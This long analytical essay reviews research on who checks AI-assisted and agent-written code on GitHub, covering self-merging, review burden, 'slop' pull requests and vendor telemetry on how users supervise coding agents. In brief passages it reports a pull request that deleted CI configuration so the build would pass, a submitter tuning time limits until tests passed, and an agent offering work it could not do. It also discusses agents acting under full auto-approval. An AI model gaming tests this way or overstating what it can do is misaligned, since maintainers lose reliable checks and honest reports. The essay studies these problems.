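
- 4.52 times as many review comments
- a 31% lower acceptance rate
- 5.16 times as long a wait before merging
- 2.15 times as many commits and 1.47 times as many changed files

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers generate more code and leave reviewers to verify it. They also read the 15 most-commented feature pull requests from the less active half. In one, from Roboflow's repository, the submitter kept adding commits to adjust time limits until the automatic tests passed. In another, at the software company Sentry, the code had to be adapted to the project's existing privacy rules.

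These cases show that reviewing AI-assisted code can take a lot of work, but the researchers chose the most heavily discussed pull requests, which guaranteed that result. The longer wait doesn't measure reviewers' effort either, since a pull request can sit untouched for a week. The researchers removed bots from the list of submitters but don't describe removing bots' comments. Automated reviewers write most of the comments on agentic pull requests, so some of the difference could come from less active people working in projects that use automated reviewers.

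Commits per year is a rough measure of skill. Someone with a 15-year-old account and 3,000 commits scores 200, while someone who opened an account three months ago and had an agent make 300 commits scores 1,200. Asdaque and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced developer who does little on GitHub would count as inexperienced.

### Who merged the pull requests

Neither study reports who merged the pull requests, but figures from other studies of AIDev allow a rough estimate. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that 71.5% of the curated pull requests, about 24,000, were merged. At the 77.51% self-merge rate reported in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, submitters would have merged about 18,600 of these themselves.

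Hardly any of those 18,600 can have been agents merging their own work, because *Collaborator or Assistant?* found only 54 merges by automated accounts. So people merged at least 18,500 of their own pull requests. The ownership study counts 19,263 merged pull requests from people's accounts, so somebody else could have merged only about 700 of them. Even if all 700 came from non-owners, non-owners still merged about 95% of their own pull requests.

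This assumes that the studies classified accounts in the same way, but small differences would not change the result much.

The non-owners in the AI-assisted group were therefore mostly people with merge rights. In most cases the submitter was the only maintainer involved, so maintainers were not approving strangers' AI-written code without checking it. Self-merges were less common for human-written code, so the non-owners in that group probably included many more outsiders. This difference may largely explain the reversal between the two halves of the table.

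Self-merging also changes the meaning of the second study's results. Its waiting times cover merged pull requests, so they mostly measure how long people took to merge their own changes. That can include waiting for a colleague's approval, a normal step in many company projects, but it can also include time when the person wasn't working. If less active people more often worked in projects that require approval, their pull requests would have more comments and longer waits even if their code was just as good.

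### How both results can be true

Ownership concerns one project, while commit activity covers everything a person does on GitHub. A maintainer of one old library who makes 30 commits a year is an owner but is probably in the less active half. A prolific developer who joined a project last month is active but owns nothing there.

Differences in activity alone could produce results like these. Suppose active people's pull requests merge 90% of the time and less active people's 60% of the time, whether or not they own the code. If active people open 83% of non-owners' pull requests and 43% of owners', the merge rates would be 85% for non-owners and 73% for owners, almost exactly what Gao and colleagues found. The less active half's merge rate would be a third lower than the active half's, close to the 31% in the other study. Nobody has sorted the same pull requests by both ownership and activity,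 so the real proportions are unknown.

One prolific account could produce much of this pattern. Mochi has about 7,600 merged pull requests. If a single account opened them all, it must belong to a non-owner, because no other group in the ownership study has that many merged pull requests. Without them, the non-owners' merge rate would fall from 84.8% to about 71%, or slightly higher if some of the account's other pull requests were not merged, and their advantage over owners would nearly disappear.

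The same account would almost certainly be in the more active half in the other study, and could lower that group's average number of comments. Suppose half of the group's pull requests came from this account and had no comments, while the rest averaged 0.4. The group's average would then be 0.2. If less active people's pull requests averaged 0.9 comments, the ratio between the two groups would be 4.5 with the account included and 2.25 without it. The concentration in mochi is well documented, but neither study reports results that exclude the largest accounts or repositories.

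Someone who is very active in a project but owns none of its code may have joined after the ownership date, or their commits and pull requests may be under different names. Git, the program that records changes, identifies people by whatever name and email address they entered on their computer, while a pull request shows a GitHub username. If researchers don't connect the two, a project's founder can look like a newcomer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not resolve such aliases, and nobody has measured how many people this affected. Even among human-written pull requests, non-owners opened about 61%, which seems high given how little of most projects' code comes from casual contributors.

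Easier tasks are another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted pull requests may mostly deal with simple problems, but they did not test this. Asdaque and colleagues partly tested it by comparing people within 11 types of task, and the less active half had a lower acceptance rate in 10 of them. Differences in the type of task therefore can't explain the whole gap. Differences in difficulty within each type still might, because a documentation change can be one corrected typo or an entire manual. The number of commits isn't a good measure of difficulty, because reviewers' requests also lead to more commits.

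Differences between agents probably matter less here, because both of the apparently conflicting results exclude pull requests from agents' own accounts, and Codex opened about 92% of the rest. The differences are large in AIDev as a whole, where Nachuma and Zibran report merge rates of 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot.

### How much human review there is

A self-merged pull request may still have been reviewed by somebody else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review on 61.4% of the curated pull requests. Only agents had reviewed about 23%, and people had taken part in reviewing 15.9%.

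The last figure is probably too low. The 39,122 comments in that analysis match the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments, and the dataset keeps formal reviews and comments on specific lines in separate tables. The analysis would therefore have missed an approval without a discussion comment. Russo included formal reviews and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests had a review or comment from an account other than the submitter's, though some of those accounts were bots.

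The comparison between agentic and human-written pull requests depends heavily on which repositories are included. In repositories with both kinds in the sample, people took part in 30.1% of agentic pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, the rate for agentic pull requests was only about 10%, calculated from the same counts. Across all repositories, people therefore took part in agentic pull requests about half as often as in the human-written sample, but most of that gap comes from which repositories the agents worked in.

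Gao and colleagues also took their human-written pull requests from AIDev's repositories, but they pooled all the repositories before comparing agentic and human-written pull requests. Suppose one repository has a single developer, 7,000 agentic pull requests and 100 human-written ones, and none are reviewed. Another has 100 agentic and 10,000 human-written ones, and all are reviewed. Within each repository, both kinds have the same review rate, but the pooled rates are about 1% for agentic pull requests and 99% for human-written ones.

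Some evidence suggests that people review agentic and human-written pull requests differently, even in the same repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agentic pull requests than of human-written ones. Most of the interventions gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions. Russo found that 9.6% of agentic pull requests and 2.9% of human-written ones in the same repositories merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Two minutes is too short to read much code, though the person who opened the pull request may have read it beforehand.

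#### One person in charge

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined how many people handled each of 25,264 agentic pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person was both the only reviewer and the only human who added commits. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed and nobody added commits.

In July 2026, Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* described this as one developer who "reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing, and merges it". The data don't establish that the developer reads or fixes the code. The study seems to count whoever merged or closed a pull request as its reviewer, since nearly nine in ten agentic pull requests can't have had a reviewer in the usual sense if most have no recorded review. The share with human commits may also be too high, because the study treats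 a commit as human unless its author, committer or message names an agent or a bot. An agent's work recorded under the user's name would therefore count as human.

The study is more convincing about how unevenly people use agents. The median repository had one or two agentic pull requests in three months, but projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2. There were 343 of these small projects, so a single one with 7,600 pull requests would add 22 to their average. The exact figure of 50.2 is doubtful, because the averages for small, medium and large projects imply about 30,000 pull requests, more than the study contains.

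Raida told Help Net Security that even small projects with more than 30 agentic pull requests mostly still relied on one reviewer, so heavier use of agents did not bring in more people. Pull requests merged at nearly the same rate whether one person handled them (81.2%) or several did (80.3%). This comparison is weak evidence of whether a second person improves the code, because people working alone most often worked on new features, while groups most often worked on fixes.

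#### Longer conversations about agents' code

When people do comment on an agent's code, the discussion tends to be slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started averaged 1.76 comments when a person had written the code and 11.8% more when an agent had, which is about one extra comment for every five conversations.

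The extra comments don't necessarily mean more checking, because the count includes the agent's replies. An agent usually replies to a review comment, while a human author may fix the problem without replying. In one example, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The conversation ran to 16 turns, and the reviewer eventually asked the agent not to offer things it couldn't do.

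Reviewers' first comments also led directly to a code change less often when an agent had written the code (17.5%, compared with 47.6% for human-written code). Questions about purpose or design made up 17% of reviewers' comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Perhaps reviewers saw less point in asking an agent why it had done something.

Zhong and colleagues identified agents' code by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted work that people did with Codex, Cursor or Claude Code as human-written. The results apply mainly to agents with their own accounts. They also cover only code that someone chose to discuss, so they do not rule out that most agentic pull requests had no human review.

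### Comparisons within repositories

Russo has done the most careful work so far on separating the effect of the repository from other factors. He found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agentic pull requests took to merge or close, after adjusting for the agent, the type and size of the change, and the project's popularity. Whether a pull request got any review or comment also depended heavily on the repository.

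He also compared agentic and human-written pull requests in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories in how long they took was 1.76 times as large for agentic pull requests as for human-written ones. One project may merge agents' work in minutes while another takes days, even if the two handle people's code at similar speeds.

Russo recorded the formal relationship between each repository and the person who started the agent. Repository owners and members of the organisation behind the repository started 43.8% of agentic pull requests, invited collaborators and earlier contributors started 32.1%, and outsiders started 3.7%. He could not identify the person for the rest. By contrast, 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests in the ownership study came from non-owners. One likely reason for the difference is that Russo used at most 200 agentic pull requests from each repository,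 so mochi could not dominate his results. Some outsiders may also have become contributors when their first change merged.

This relationship explained about a tenth of the differences between repositories in how often they rejected agentic pull requests, and almost none of the differences in speed. So having more insiders who use agents is not the main reason repositories differ. This finding is about differences between projects, and Russo does not report whether, within one project, insiders' agentic pull requests got less checking than outsiders'.

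Nachuma and Zibran also accounted for similarities among pull requests in the same repository. This makes their margins of error more realistic, but their method still compares pull requests from different repositories. They found that pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to merge. This doesn't show that review improved the code, because an approval counts as a review and is often the last step before a merge.

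A direct test would compare people with and without merge rights in the same repository and record who merged each change. AIDev may be too small for this. At most about 700 of its curated pull requests from people's own accounts were merged because somebody else accepted them, and these are probably spread across many projects.

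## Who does the checking after AI tools arrive: before-and-after studies

Studies that follow projects over several years can show how much core and peripheral contributors already differed before they had AI, which comparing their AI-assisted code at a single time can't. Two such studies cover the arrival of GitHub Copilot's code completion. Both estimate that core contributors' reviewing rose by about 6%, although one estimate is weak, and their results differ on whose output grew most. Later research found that projects merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that those contributors trusted AI too much.

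### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences estimates an AI tool's effect by comparing the change in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that didn't. This subtracts the change common to both groups, which a simple before-and-after comparison would count as part of the tool's effect. Suppose maintainers of Python projects reviewed 20 pull requests a month before the tool arrived and 26 afterwards, while maintainers of Java projects, where the tool didn't work, went from 20 to 24. The estimated effect of the tool is 6 − 4 = 2 reviews a month.

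The estimate is right only if reviewing would have grown by the same amount in both groups without the tool. If Python was attracting new users faster than Java, part of the two-review increase would have happened anyway. Researchers can check whether reviewing followed the same trend in both groups before the tool arrived, but they can't observe whether that would have continued without it.

### Copilot in Microsoft's projects

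In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied GitHub's limited preview of Copilot, which began in June 2021. During the preview, GitHub endorsed Copilot for five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in seven others, including Java and C++, from a year before the preview to a year after. They chose Microsoft because its employees were among the few people with access, but the researchers couldn't see who used Copilot.

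They also followed 1,699 people and defined the core as the 25% who made the most commits before the preview. The percentages below come from the paper's estimates for each quarter of contributors.

| Commits before the preview | Change in commits | Change in pull requests | Change in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
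| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Highest quarter (core) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code and left core contributors to check it. The evidence that core contributors did more reviews is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. There is stronger evidence that they reviewed in more repositories, with an estimated increase of 5.4%.

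Extra reviewing is also unlikely to explain why core contributors made fewer commits. They had averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year, so the estimates imply about 185 fewer commits and 11 more reviews a year, or about 15 fewer commits and one more review a month.

A more likely explanation for at least part of the fall is how the researchers chose the core contributors. If two people alternate between 1,200 commits one year and 800 the next, with their busy years in opposite years, the one whose busy year comes first counts as core. That person then appears to slow down by a third and the other to speed up by half, even if neither uses an AI tool. Comparing core contributors in supported languages with core contributors in unsupported ones would remove this effect, but the comparison group in the published equation is unsupported-language contributors of every activity level. This flaw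 can't easily explain the rise in core reviews, because people coming off an unusually busy year would probably review less too.

The researchers kept only people who had taken part in more than three of the Microsoft repositories, so the "peripheral" contributors in this sample weren't strangers sending a single fix, either. Some of them may have been employees with merge rights.

#### More rework

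Pull requests in the supported languages needed 2.4% more rework, which Xu and colleagues measured as commits added after the first submission. The effect grew during the year, as we would expect if more people were starting to use Copilot.

They interpret the extra rework as a sign of lower-quality code, but larger pull requests could also explain it. The same projects added 17.7% more lines of code but opened only 4.3% more pull requests, so the average pull request probably grew by more than a tenth. The researchers adjusted for the number of pull requests but not for their size. Follow-up commits can also come from more careful reviewers, or from authors who catch their own mistakes first.

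### Copilot across GitHub

Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, had better information about who used Copilot. GitHub gave them the monthly share of each project's developers who used it, so they could compare 4,491 projects that used Copilot with 3,146 that didn't, from January 2021 to December 2022. They used the records of projects without Copilot to estimate what would have happened in each Copilot project if it hadn't used the tool. This technique can correct for some differences in trends, but they detected none here, so the results rest on much the same assumption as difference-in-differences.

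Projects that used Copilot merged 5.9% more pull requests. The average time from submission to merge, which Song and colleagues call coordination time, rose by 8%. Core developers completed 5.9% more reviews, the same increase as in merged pull requests, so reviewing seems to have kept pace with the code.

Most of the extra reviewing came from more core developers taking part. The number who reviewed rose by 3.6%, while reviews per reviewer rose by 1.6%. This doesn't fit well with Xu and colleagues' account, in which a growing burden falls on fewer and fewer experts.

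Song and colleagues also found that merged pull requests rose more for core developers (6.1%) than for peripheral ones (5.4%), and that the core's share of all merged pull requests rose by 5.4 percentage points from an average of 83%. These results are hard to reconcile, because growth of 6.1% and 5.4% would have raised the core's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The estimates use different sets of projects and separate comparisons, which may explain the discrepancy, but the size of the core's advantage is very uncertain.

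There is better evidence that peripheral developers' code needed more discussion. Comments per merged pull request rose by 12.6% for peripheral developers and 4.1% for core developers. The time from first review to merge rose by 11.5% for peripheral developers and 7.4% for core developers. Peripheral developers were more likely to use Copilot (30%, compared with 20% of core developers), so greater use can't explain core developers' larger gain in output.

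### Why the two studies differ

| | Xu and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Owned by Microsoft | Active projects across GitHub |
| Comparison | Supported and unsupported languages | Projects that used Copilot and projects that didn't |
| What they followed for core and periphery | Each person's activity | Each group's total in a project |
| Main measure of output | Commits | Merged pull requests |
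| Main risk | The languages were on different trends | Growing projects chose to use Copilot |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The fall in core output appears in commits, whose number depends on how people divide up their work. The estimates for core pull requests are close, with a rise of 6.7% in Microsoft's projects, which was not statistically significant, and 6.1% across GitHub. The estimates for core reviews are also close, at 6.5% and 5.9%.

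The studies' results differ more for peripheral contributors, perhaps partly because the Microsoft study counted all submitted pull requests, while Song and colleagues counted only merged ones. If peripheral contributors sent many more changes and reviewers rejected a larger share, submissions would rise faster than merges. The Microsoft figures may also be too high, because people who had done little before the preview could not do much less afterward.

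Neither comparison is clearly better. A project rarely picks its language because of Copilot, so self-selection is less of a problem for the Microsoft study. Song and colleagues know which projects used the tool, but a project that expects a busy year may be more likely to adopt it. They tried several corrections, including comparing only projects that used the same supported code editor. The direction of the results stayed the same, although a simpler method roughly halved both main estimates.

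Both studies concern code completion, which predates coding agents. Copilot suggested code as a person typed, so that person had at least a brief chance to read each suggestion before accepting or ignoring it. An agent can write an entire change while its user does something else. Neither the 6% increase in core reviewing nor the 2.4% increase in rework is therefore a good forecast of how agents affect a project.

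### When AI joins the review

AI can also take over some of the checking, but this hasn't clearly reduced maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) followed maintainers of Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026, comparing 689 who began receiving Copilot reviews with 1,902 who never did. After the reviews began, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each.

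Maintainers may have started using Copilot because they expected more work, in which case the tool didn't cause all of the increase. The increase was also small for most of them, since the paper's averages imply that a typical maintainer reviewed fewer than two pull requests a month. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were bots that follow fixed rules, not coding agents.

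### One-time contributors in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* covers the period when agents became common and tests maintainers' complaints against the records of 294 popular repositories. AI had spread too widely by then to leave a natural comparison group, so the researchers used weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, then compared the forecast with the actual figures.

| | Pull requests, compared with forecast | Merge rate, compared with forecast |
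|---|---|---|
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | −18.18% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| Everyone | +6.80% | −1.06% |

One-time contributors are people who opened exactly one pull request or issue in a repository. The 18.18% fall is relative to the forecast and equals about nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to 41%.

Most of the extra pull requests came from recurring contributors, who opened about 497 more a week than forecast across the 294 repositories. One-time contributors opened only 25 more. Kibana, a data visualisation tool from the company Elastic, received an average of 181 more pull requests a week in 2025 than in 2024, an increase equal to about a third of the total excess. Some of the apparent increase in outside contributions may therefore be companies' own staff writing more code.

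The lower merge rate and the extra pull requests imply that one-time contributors sent about 50 more unmerged pull requests a week than forecast, or one extra every five or six weeks for the average repository. A few projects probably received far more.

The forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. The overall merge rate fell by 1.06%, less than the rate for either group fell, even though the mix of the two groups barely changed. The large fall for one-time contributors is probably real, but its exact size depends heavily on the forecast. The researchers repeated the test with January 2024 as a false starting date and found no effect on pull requests. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth or maintainers becoming quicker to reject strangers.

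The definition of a one-time contributor could also have lowered the merge rate. People whose first pull request is rejected are less likely to send another, so they tend to stay in the one-time group. If rejected newcomers gave up more often in 2025, the group's merge rate would have fallen even if reviewers rejected the same share of newcomers as before.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

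Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had already judged to be "slop", a common name for low-quality content that people produce with little effort using AI. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with titles or labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May.

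These pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most opened only one, but one account opened 52. The study doesn't classify the contributors by their earlier work in the project, so we can't tell from it how many were newcomers. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, received 42% of the total.

Projects closed 97.9% of the labelled pull requests without merging them and merged 0.6%, with the rest still open. They closed half of the unmerged ones within about six hours. The low merge rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers usually apply a label like "slop" after deciding to reject a pull request. The total is also a minimum, since many projects presumably close such pull requests without labelling them.

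About two-thirds linked to a related issue, so many authors were at least responding to something the project had discussed. Only 13.9% disclosed using AI when they opened the pull request. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of their decisions, mostly in the two largest repositories. The reasons they did give included:

- breaking the project's AI policy (141)
- changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122)
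- simply looking AI-generated (117)
- duplicating another open pull request (76)
- insufficient evidence that the author had verified the change (67)
- an incorrect fix (64)
- a failed build (42)

Maintainers who close changes because they look AI-generated may sometimes be rejecting a beginner's own work, although only 4.1% of authors protested.

### Over-trust or extra work

Several of these pull requests suggest that nobody checked the code properly. One removed the project's CI configuration so that the build would pass, which anyone who read the change carefully should have noticed.

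But such evidence covers a minority of cases. Maintainers and bots cited insufficient verification, an incorrect fix or a failed build at most 183 times, about 10% of the pull requests the researchers could still read. Some of the unexplained closures may have had the same causes. However, a pull request that duplicates another or breaches policy creates work for a reviewer even if its author tested the code thoroughly.

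People sometimes fail to check code for reasons other than over-trusting AI. Practitioners quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* described people sending AI-written changes to make their GitHub profiles look better to employers. Someone who sends twenty unread changes and expects projects to accept one may judge the agent's reliability accurately. They don't check because a rejection does them almost no harm and the maintainer does the reading. Teaching this person about AI's mistakes would change little, but a limit on open pull requests might help.

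Researchers could distinguish over-trust from indifference by asking contributors, when they submit a change, how likely it is to work, and then testing the change. Over-trusting contributors would consistently overestimate those odds, while indifferent ones might admit they had no idea.

The extra rejections fit the earlier prediction that outsiders' unchecked code would mostly create work for reviewers. That prediction also requires reviewers to catch the faults. The best evidence on this comes from the code completion period. Song and colleagues found no significant change in bug reports per merged pull request after projects started using Copilot. Reviewers may have caught additional faults, or Copilot's users may not have produced any. The bug reports aren't linked to particular changes, so we can't tell whether core or peripheral contributors' code caused them.

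## Tool telemetry and experiments on experience and reliance

Repository records show which changes people merged but very little about how they worked with an agent beforehand. Companies that make coding agents can see some of this in their usage logs (telemetry), and researchers can plant faults in AI-written code to see who finds them. The logs show that heavy users let agents work more freely than new users, and that developers with longer careers accept more of what agents write. Neither finding is good evidence that either group trusts agents too much. In the most direct experiment so far, skilled programmers caught more planted faults than beginners, while experience with agents made no detectable difference.

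None of these sources compares core with peripheral contributors. They mostly compare people by experience, which can mean:

- tool experience, or how long or how often someone has used a coding agent
- years in the profession
- task expertise, or how well someone understands the particular problem they have given the agent

Someone can have a lot of one kind of experience and very little of another. In the invented project, Ben has written much of the code but may never have used a coding agent. Elif, who joined last month, could have 15 years in the profession and have run a thousand agent sessions. Farid would be an expert on a bug in his own module and perhaps a beginner on one in the translations. Core contributors probably have more task expertise than peripheral ones for most changes to their project, but they don't necessarily have more tool experience. When Copilot offered only code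 completion, peripheral developers were more likely to use it than core ones.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

The largest source on tool experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

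Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one prompt. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but switching to auto-approval could raise the interruption rate even if nobody watched more closely. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are. If auto-approval then rises from 20% to 40% of equally long sessions, interruptions rise from 5% to 9%, as in the data. The real difference between the two modes is probably smaller, so experienced users may well be more watchful too. Separate interruption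 rates for each mode would show whether they are.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with faults. Some people interrupted the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day or more. People who distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic also points out that new users start with manual approval, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

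A developer who auto-approves an agent's actions for half an hour can still read every line of its code before merging. Developers seem to pay more attention to the finished code than to the agent's actions. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspected the changed lines when reviewing an agent's code, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Skipping approvals is riskier when an agent could delete files or leak passwords, because reading the code afterwards won't undo the damage.

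The complacency prediction was that checking would fall with tool experience, even on changes where the agent often fails. The logs fit a fall in checking, if approving actions counts as checking, but they can't test whether it extends to those changes because they don't show which faults people missed. Less supervision can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged those successes, so they are weaker evidence than a count of working programs.

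### Years in the profession

The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, reports that each standard deviation of extra work experience went with a roughly 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's edits. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* puts the standard deviation at 6.6 years and reports that the pattern remained after adjusting for role, sector and seniority. The 6% is relative to the average, so if a typical developer accepted half of the agent's edits, someone with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%.

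Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, showed the opposite pattern, with junior developers more likely to accept its suggestions. This may be because Tab predicts what a person is about to type, and experienced developers often have something more specific in mind. An agent works from instructions, which experienced developers may write better. They also seem to prepare more, as LeadDev reports that they were more likely to begin by asking the agent to interpret code or plan the work.

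Schulz suggests that experienced developers may direct agents better, choose better-defined tasks, or feel more confident that they can evaluate the result. Only the last explanation involves trust, and that confidence could be justified.

An invented example shows why a higher acceptance rate can go with less over-trust:

| | Experienced developer | Newer developer |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the agent proposes | 100 | 100 |
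| Sound edits accepted | 88 of 90 | 65 of 70 |
| Faulty edits accepted | 2 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 80% |

The experienced developer accepts more edits than the newer one because clearer instructions produce better edits. But the newer developer accepts half of the faulty edits. Usage logs contain only the overall acceptance rate (last row), while judging over-trust requires the acceptance rate for faulty edits (the row above).

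How often people accept suggestions can still be informative when they have similar skills and tasks. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave students a code completion tool that sometimes tested whether they were paying attention. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on these tests, and those who spent longer on each suggestion did better. The study looked at autocomplete, where accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, so its findings may not apply to agents.

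Sarkar's study found that companies merged 39% more pull requests once the agent became Cursor's default mode, and the share they later reverted did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but the comparison involved only 24 organisations with access to the agent and 8 without it, according to RDEL. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. The study doesn't show whether the people who accepted the most edits caused more or fewer of the reverts.

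Anthropic and Cursor were studying their own products, and both benefit if experienced people appear to use agents well. Sarkar works at the University of Chicago rather than Cursor, but his data come from one company's customers. The logs are valuable because outsiders can't observe this behaviour at a similar scale, but that also makes the results hard for others to check.

### Task expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people understood the problem they gave the agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user from novice to expert on that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules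 a reconciliation script had to follow would count as an expert.

The main outcome was "verified success", which meant that Claude judged the user to have achieved their aim and that at least one firm sign supported this, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. These figures compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of those sessions without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

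Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. An accountant who sends one fix to an open-source bookkeeping program is a peripheral contributor, but may know better than its maintainers whether its totals are correct.

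Part of the gap between novices and others comes from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude rated expertise partly by what people asked it to verify, so someone who asks for tests can get a higher rating, and passing tests also provide the evidence needed for verified success. The looser measure, at least partial success, doesn't require such evidence. On that measure, the rate was 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for intermediates and above. This is probably a fairer indication that expertise helps, although Claude still judged both expertise and success from the same transcript.

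Verified success also doesn't mean the code is correct, because a commit counts as evidence of success even if nobody read the code. Each expert prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. If experts checked the same amount per prompt as novices, they would check a much smaller share of the agent's work.

### Earlier experiments on security and speed

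Experiments can measure over-trust more directly because the researchers know, or can find out, where the faults are. In 2023, Perry and colleagues had 47 students and professionals write security-related code, some of them with help from an early OpenAI model. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with AI wrote less secure code, and that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the model's output. Other experiments from that period had different results. Sandoval and colleagues found at most 10% more security bugs among students who had AI help, and Asare and colleagues found that Copilot's users wrote more secure code on harder problems.

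Jost and colleagues ran a larger trial with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Participants built the login and link-management parts of a small website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The researchers checked the 138 working solutions for five kinds of vulnerability and gave a point for each one avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not clearly larger than chance would produce.

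Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but the effect was small. An extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 43% according to the paper's text and by 23% according to its results table. For someone who would otherwise score two out of five, that means an extra 0.4 or 0.25 points. Developers who reported security experience did no better, averaging 1.95 compared with 2.20 for those who reported none, though a single course was enough to count as experience.

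This result doesn't show that experienced programmers are better at catching AI's mistakes. The estimate combines the groups with and without Gemini, so it may only reflect that experienced people write safer code. Nearly everyone also missed some faults. In all three groups, at least 93% of the websites were open to cross-site request forgery, where another site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

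A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools slowed down a group of 16 experienced open-source developers. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the developers greatly overestimated how much the tools helped, even after many hours of use. The only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked 38% faster, but one person can't show that experience with the tool made the difference. The trial is relevant here because these developers resemble core contributors more than any other group in this section, and they misjudged AI's effect on their own work. But it measured speed, so it can't show whether they missed faults.

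A small debugging experiment, *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), addressed the question more directly, because its researchers could prove mathematically whether each fix was correct. Expert programmers often recognised when the model was making things up, while novices were at serious risk of following it, though complete novices did benefit on simple bugs. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than today's agents. Their mistakes are presumably harder to recognise.

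### Who catches planted faults

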